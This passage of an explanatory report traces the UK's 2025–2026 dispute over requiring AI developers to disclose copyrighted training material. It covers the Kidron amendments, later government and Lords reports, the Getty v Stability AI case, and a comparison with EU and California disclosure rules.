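Kidron had an unusual advantage because the bill had started in the Lords. Under the Parliament Acts, the Commons can eventually pass most bills without the agreement of the Lords, but not bills that started there. If each House insisted on its position and neither offered an alternative, the bill would fall.

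Jones warned peers on 4 June that they were close to that point. According to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025), she listed what the country would lose, including new offences against intimate deepfakes and a process to preserve the data of children who had died, which Kidron had supported. She also appealed to the primacy of the elected House.

Lord Wallace of Tankerness, a Liberal Democrat, pointed out that a vote for Kidron would not kill the bill, because the Commons could still offer an alternative. The vote that followed sent the bill back to the Commons with 49F still in it, according to UK Parliament's record.

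Jones had brought amendments of her own that day, numbered 49H to 49M, which turned promises she had made on 2 June into legal duties. Kidron's successful motion displaced them. On 10 June the Commons put the government's terms forward again as five amendments, which the House of Lords' *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) numbers 49P to 49T. They changed the duties that ministers had offered before the letter in these ways:

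- The government had nine months from Royal Assent, instead of 12, to publish the economic assessment and the copyright report.
- The report had to cover the enforcement of any new requirements.
- It also had to deal with AI systems developed outside the UK. Viscount Camrose, for the Conservatives, had asked on 12 May for the report to cover the use of British works abroad.
- If the two documents were not out within six months, the technology secretary had to give Parliament a statement on progress towards them.

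Jones refused to add a draft bill, saying it would prejudge the results and might even delay reform. She said the government planned to legislate after the reports, but none of the amendments required it to. The new duties applied only to the government and did not require AI companies to disclose anything.

Peers accepted these terms on 11 June. The Conservative front bench had said a week earlier that it did not want "protracted ping-pong" and would in the end respect the will of the Commons, so Kidron would probably have struggled to win another vote. The bill became the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 on 19 June, so any progress statement was due by mid-December 2025 and the two full documents by mid-March 2026.

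## What became of the demand after the Act

The Act put duties on ministers but none on AI companies, so the campaign carried on. In September 2025 some of its best-known supporters wrote to Starmer again. Kyle and Bryant had promised a working group of MPs and peers, but both had just left their posts in a reshuffle and nobody had yet set it up, according to CEPIC's press release for the new letter, *UK Creators Demand Prime Minister Recognise Creators’ Human Rights And Protect Copyright* (2025).

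### The human rights letter

The signatories wrote on 15 September, shortly before Donald Trump's state visit, during which ministers hoped to finalise a technology agreement with the United States. The list of signatories has 78 entries, 34 for organisations and 44 for individuals. Paul McCartney, Elton John and Kate Bush signed both this letter and the one in May.

In May the signatories had argued mainly from the value of the creative industries. This time they accused the government of violating human rights, and relied on three treaties:

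- The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights gives authors a right to the protection of their "moral and material interests" in their work.
- The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, makes protection automatic, so authors don't have to register their works.
- The first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the "peaceful enjoyment" of possessions, which include copyright.

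They argued that a state can breach these rights by failing to enforce its own law, and that ministers had done so when they removed Kidron's amendments from the data bill.

The signatories' best legal argument was based on the European Convention on Human Rights, because the Human Rights Act 1998 lets people rely on it in British courts. But a court would probably hesitate to find a violation. Copyright owners can already sue, and the signatories would have had to show that the state must also help them find the evidence. They quoted a minister's statement in the debate of 22 May that AI models had already absorbed much content, "usually from other territories and under the current law", and treated it as an admission. But if the copying took place in other countries, it is harder to blame Britain for not preventing it.

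The signatories used harsher language than in May, accusing the government of "shocking indifference to mass theft". In May, the word "theft" had appeared only in the press release. But they asked for less, because there was no longer an amendment to accept. They asked Starmer to explain why ministers had blocked transparency and would do nothing to make existing law enforceable. They said they were considering their "further options", which hinted at legal action. Starmer does not appear to have replied in public.

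Kidron complained in the press release that ministers had "packed their Industry Working Groups with US interests". The UK government held four technical working groups in November and December, including one on transparency. Participants generally agreed that disclosure should be "meaningful and actionable", but not on how detailed it should be. On 15 December Liz Kendall, the new technology secretary, gave Parliament the progress statement that the Act required (UK Parliament, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Progress Update*, 2025).

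### Two reports in March 2026

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026) on 6 March, before the government reported. According to PPC Land's *Lords demand AI firms disclose training data or face UK licensing freeze* (2026), the committee heard from 21 witnesses and called for a statutory transparency duty on AI developers. It also wanted ministers to reject a broad text and data mining exception for commercial AI.

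The committee blamed widespread unlicensed use and limited disclosure rather than outdated copyright law, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *Communications and Digital Committee issues AI and copyright report* (2026). The limited disclosure left owners unsure whether a company had used their work. The committee recommended that large developers explain to regulators what data they had acquired and how they had used it, and it wanted ways for creators to track the use of their work. Amendment 49B would have required companies to give information about their data directly to copyright owners.

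The government published its report and economic assessment on 18 March, just inside the nine-month deadline. Over 90% of those who answered the relevant consultation question agreed that AI developers should disclose the sources of their training material. This was to be expected, since creators and their organisations sent most of the responses, but technology firms also said they supported transparency. The two sides disagreed about how much detail companies should give and whether the law should compel them.

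Creative organisations generally wanted the law to require developers to disclose their training material in detail. The News Media Association asked for file names, permanent document codes and the name of the publisher from which a company had scraped each item. Many creative respondents thought this would cost little, because developers must already know what they trained on.

AI companies preferred general, voluntary disclosure. They said that a single item can contain several works with different owners, that many works lack reliable ownership information, and that developers don't use everything they collect. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology firms, warned that software could not accurately identify individual works without manual checking, which new firms could not afford.

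Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, told officials that documentation was not an undue burden with the right tools, and that its best-documented datasets were also the most downloaded. This is useful evidence about describing a whole dataset, but it is little evidence about the burden of identifying every work inside one.

Ministers agreed that disclosure can help copyright owners assert their rights, but they did not propose a transparency duty. They planned to develop "best practice on input transparency" with industry and experts, and to monitor the rules in other countries. This work would inform "any future potential legislation".

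The government also announced that the opt-out was no longer its "preferred way forward", but it did not choose a replacement. It decided against introducing a broad exception without an opt-out "at this time", and likewise against extending copyright law to models trained abroad. It would gather evidence on other ideas, including a narrower exception for scientific research, and keep the existing law in the meantime.

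The main reason ministers gave for delaying a transparency duty was a lack of evidence. The government's impact assessment offered only "an illustration of the likely costs and benefits" of the options and listed areas that needed more research. But the biggest gaps ministers described concerned how changes to copyright law would affect investment and licensing. A transparency duty could be introduced without changing copyright law, so these gaps were a weaker reason to delay it than the disagreement about detail and cost.

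The technology industry was also unhappy with the outcome. Antony Walker, deputy chief executive of the trade body techUK, objected that developers still needed permission to train on copyright works, which Walker argued would push training to the United States. The complaint was about the lack of a copyright exception for training, not transparency, and Walker's account of the law was close to what creators had been saying all along.

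Ministers replied to the Lords committee on 15 May in the UK government's *Government response to the Committee's report 'AI, copyright and the creative industries'* (2026). The committee's chair, Baroness Keeley, welcomed ministers' confirmation that they no longer favoured an opt-out, according to Wired-Gov's *Committee publishes Government response to AI and copyright report* (2026).

Ministers promised to review possible transparency mechanisms. They warned that disclosure could be expensive for small companies or push training overseas, according to SCL's *Committee publishes government response to AI and copyright report* (2026). The worry about small companies was reasonable, but the worry about training overseas was less so, because ministers had explained in March that a disclosure rule could apply to every company selling in a market, wherever it trained its models.

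### Burnham's government

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026. A month later Keeley (2026), in *Why Andy Burnham needs to offer the music industry protections against AI*, urged him to look at the committee's conclusions.

The new government set out its position on disclosure on 27 August, in reply to Phelan's petition, *Protect creators' rights*. Phelan had asked for a legal duty on developers to disclose the works they used "in enough detail for creators to identify use of their work", which was very close to what 49B would have required. The petition had 10,463 signatures by late August, enough for a government response but far short of the 100,000 needed for Parliament to consider a debate.

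Ministers replied that they were still studying what information would be useful to creators and what developers could reasonably provide. The results would inform "whether there is an appropriate role for government", including whether to create the duty Phelan had proposed. In June 2025 Baroness Jones had told peers that the government planned to legislate after its reports, but by August 2026 ministers were treating the need for any government role as an open question.

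It was also unclear which minister was in charge. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade had answered the petition, but Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, was in a different department and wrote to a Commons committee from the Cabinet Office in September (Narayan, 2026). A third department, for digital, culture, media and sport, was responsible for the creative industries. The trade publication World IP Review had reported Narayan's appointment in July under the headline *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister*.

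On 13 October Caroline Dinenage, who chaired the Commons committee that scrutinises the culture department, wrote to Ian Murray, the creative industries minister, to ask where responsibility for AI and copyright now lay. She had already been speaking publicly about the issue. In *Dame Caroline Dinenage MP* (2026), an interview with ALCS, the society that collects royalties for authors, she described the committee's job as holding "the Government's feet to the fire".

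Dinenage asked five other questions in the letter. She asked when the government would publish the review that was supposed to cover best practice on transparency, and when it would begin its consultation on digital replicas (AI imitations of a person's voice or face), originally planned for the summer. She also asked about the labelling of AI-generated content, support for collective licensing and the place of creators in the government's AI strategy.

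Dinenage wanted answers by 30 October. As of early December, neither a reply from Murray nor the review appears to have been published, and there is no sign of a government bill to create a transparency duty.

### The timetable under Kidron's amendments

Under each version of Kidron's amendment, the deadline would have passed before Dinenage wrote to Murray. The dates below assume that the data bill still became law on 19 June 2025 and that the government still published its report on 18 March 2026.

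| Version | What ministers would have had to produce | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 49B | Draft regulations | About 19 June 2026 |
| 49D | Draft regulations | About 18 September 2026 |
| 49F | A statement and a draft bill | About 18 June 2026 |

Eleven days before the 49B deadline, the Labour MP John McDonnell told a meeting of freelance journalists in Parliament that they were "not getting very far in terms of firm legislative commitments" (The Freelance, *ʻNo means no’*, 2026).

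Amendment 49B would not have given a novelist any information on 19 June 2026, because both Houses would still have had to approve the regulations and companies would probably have needed time to prepare. Ministers might have missed the deadline or drafted weak rules, and the change of prime minister a month later could have caused more delay.

Still, 49B would probably have given Parliament a text to debate. In May 2025, Bryant objected to 49B mainly because it would do nothing for creators for up to 12 months. Almost 19 months later, the government had not published even a draft transparency duty.

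### Getty Images v Stability AI

Kidron had argued that "what you cannot see you cannot enforce". The Getty case shows how far a copyright owner can enforce its rights when it knows that a company used its work.

Getty knew much more than most copyright owners about whether its work had been used to train AI. Stability AI had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on pictures listed in the public LAION dataset, and it admitted that some of Getty's images were among them. Some of the generated pictures included distorted versions of Getty's watermark.

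Getty sued Stability AI in Britain in January 2023. In June 2025, the month the data bill became law, Getty dropped the claim that training Stability's model had infringed its copyright. It had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain.

In November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected Getty's other copyright claim, that the model itself was an infringing import. Getty won only a narrow trade mark point about the watermarks.

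The transparency duty in 49B would not have saved Getty's training claim, because it did not expressly require companies to disclose where they had trained a model. Getty already knew that Stability had used its pictures, but it lacked evidence that the training took place in Britain.

This is consistent with Kidron's claim that owners needed to see what companies had used, since she didn't say that seeing it would be enough. An owner who doesn't know whether a company used her work is in a worse position than Getty was. But the signatories of the May letter also expected transparency to lead to licensing, and that depends on developers fearing a lawsuit. After the Getty judgment, a developer that trains abroad has less reason to fear a British court.

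Getty's appeal, still pending in March 2026, could change this. If Getty wins, copyright owners may be able to claim that a company infringes their rights by bringing a foreign-trained model into Britain. A list of the works used to train the model would then be far more valuable as evidence. The UK government said in March 2026 that the courts should settle that question.

Some copyright owners wanted ministers to ask Parliament to change the law. Ministers declined because some AI developers might then withdraw their models from Britain, release them late or remove features.

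### The European Union's training summary

Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training material. This applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, including American ones. California introduced a looser requirement in January 2026. Neither gives copyright owners as much information as 49B would have.

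| | 49B | EU summary | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual works | Owners could identify each of their works | Not required | Not required |
| Sources | Information on text and data used at every stage, including retrieval | Types and size of training data, and the main public datasets | A high-level summary of datasets, with their sources and owners |
| Crawlers | Name, purpose and the legal entity responsible | Identifiers, purpose and type of content collected | Not required |

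EU officials published a template for the summary in July 2025. A company has to list only the largest sources of scraped material, which for most firms means the top 10% of web domains by amount of content taken. It may also withhold information that would reveal trade secrets.

A British novelist can read these summaries too. If a company names a public dataset that contains pirated books, she may be able to search it for her own. If the company bought a private collection or took her book from a small website, she may learn nothing useful from the summary. If 49B had been in force, she could have looked for the book itself.

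By March 2026 there was little evidence of how well the EU system worked. Participants in the British working group on transparency said the system was still at an early stage, and some were concerned about its approach. Under the EU Act's original timetable, the European Commission could not fine companies for breaking the rule until August 2026. Companies had until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were already on the market when the rule took effect.

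The EU rule shows that a government can make disclosure a condition of selling a model, even when the company trained it elsewhere. It is much weaker evidence that 49B was feasible, because the EU does not require companies to let copyright owners find individual works, which is the difficult part.

Some respondents to the British consultation suggested a compromise in which companies would publish a general list of their sources, and a copyright owner who wanted to check for a specific breach could request details about individual works. They based this on people's existing right to ask organisations for their personal data. A small developer would not have to publish a catalogue of everything it had used, but it would still need records good enough to answer each request.
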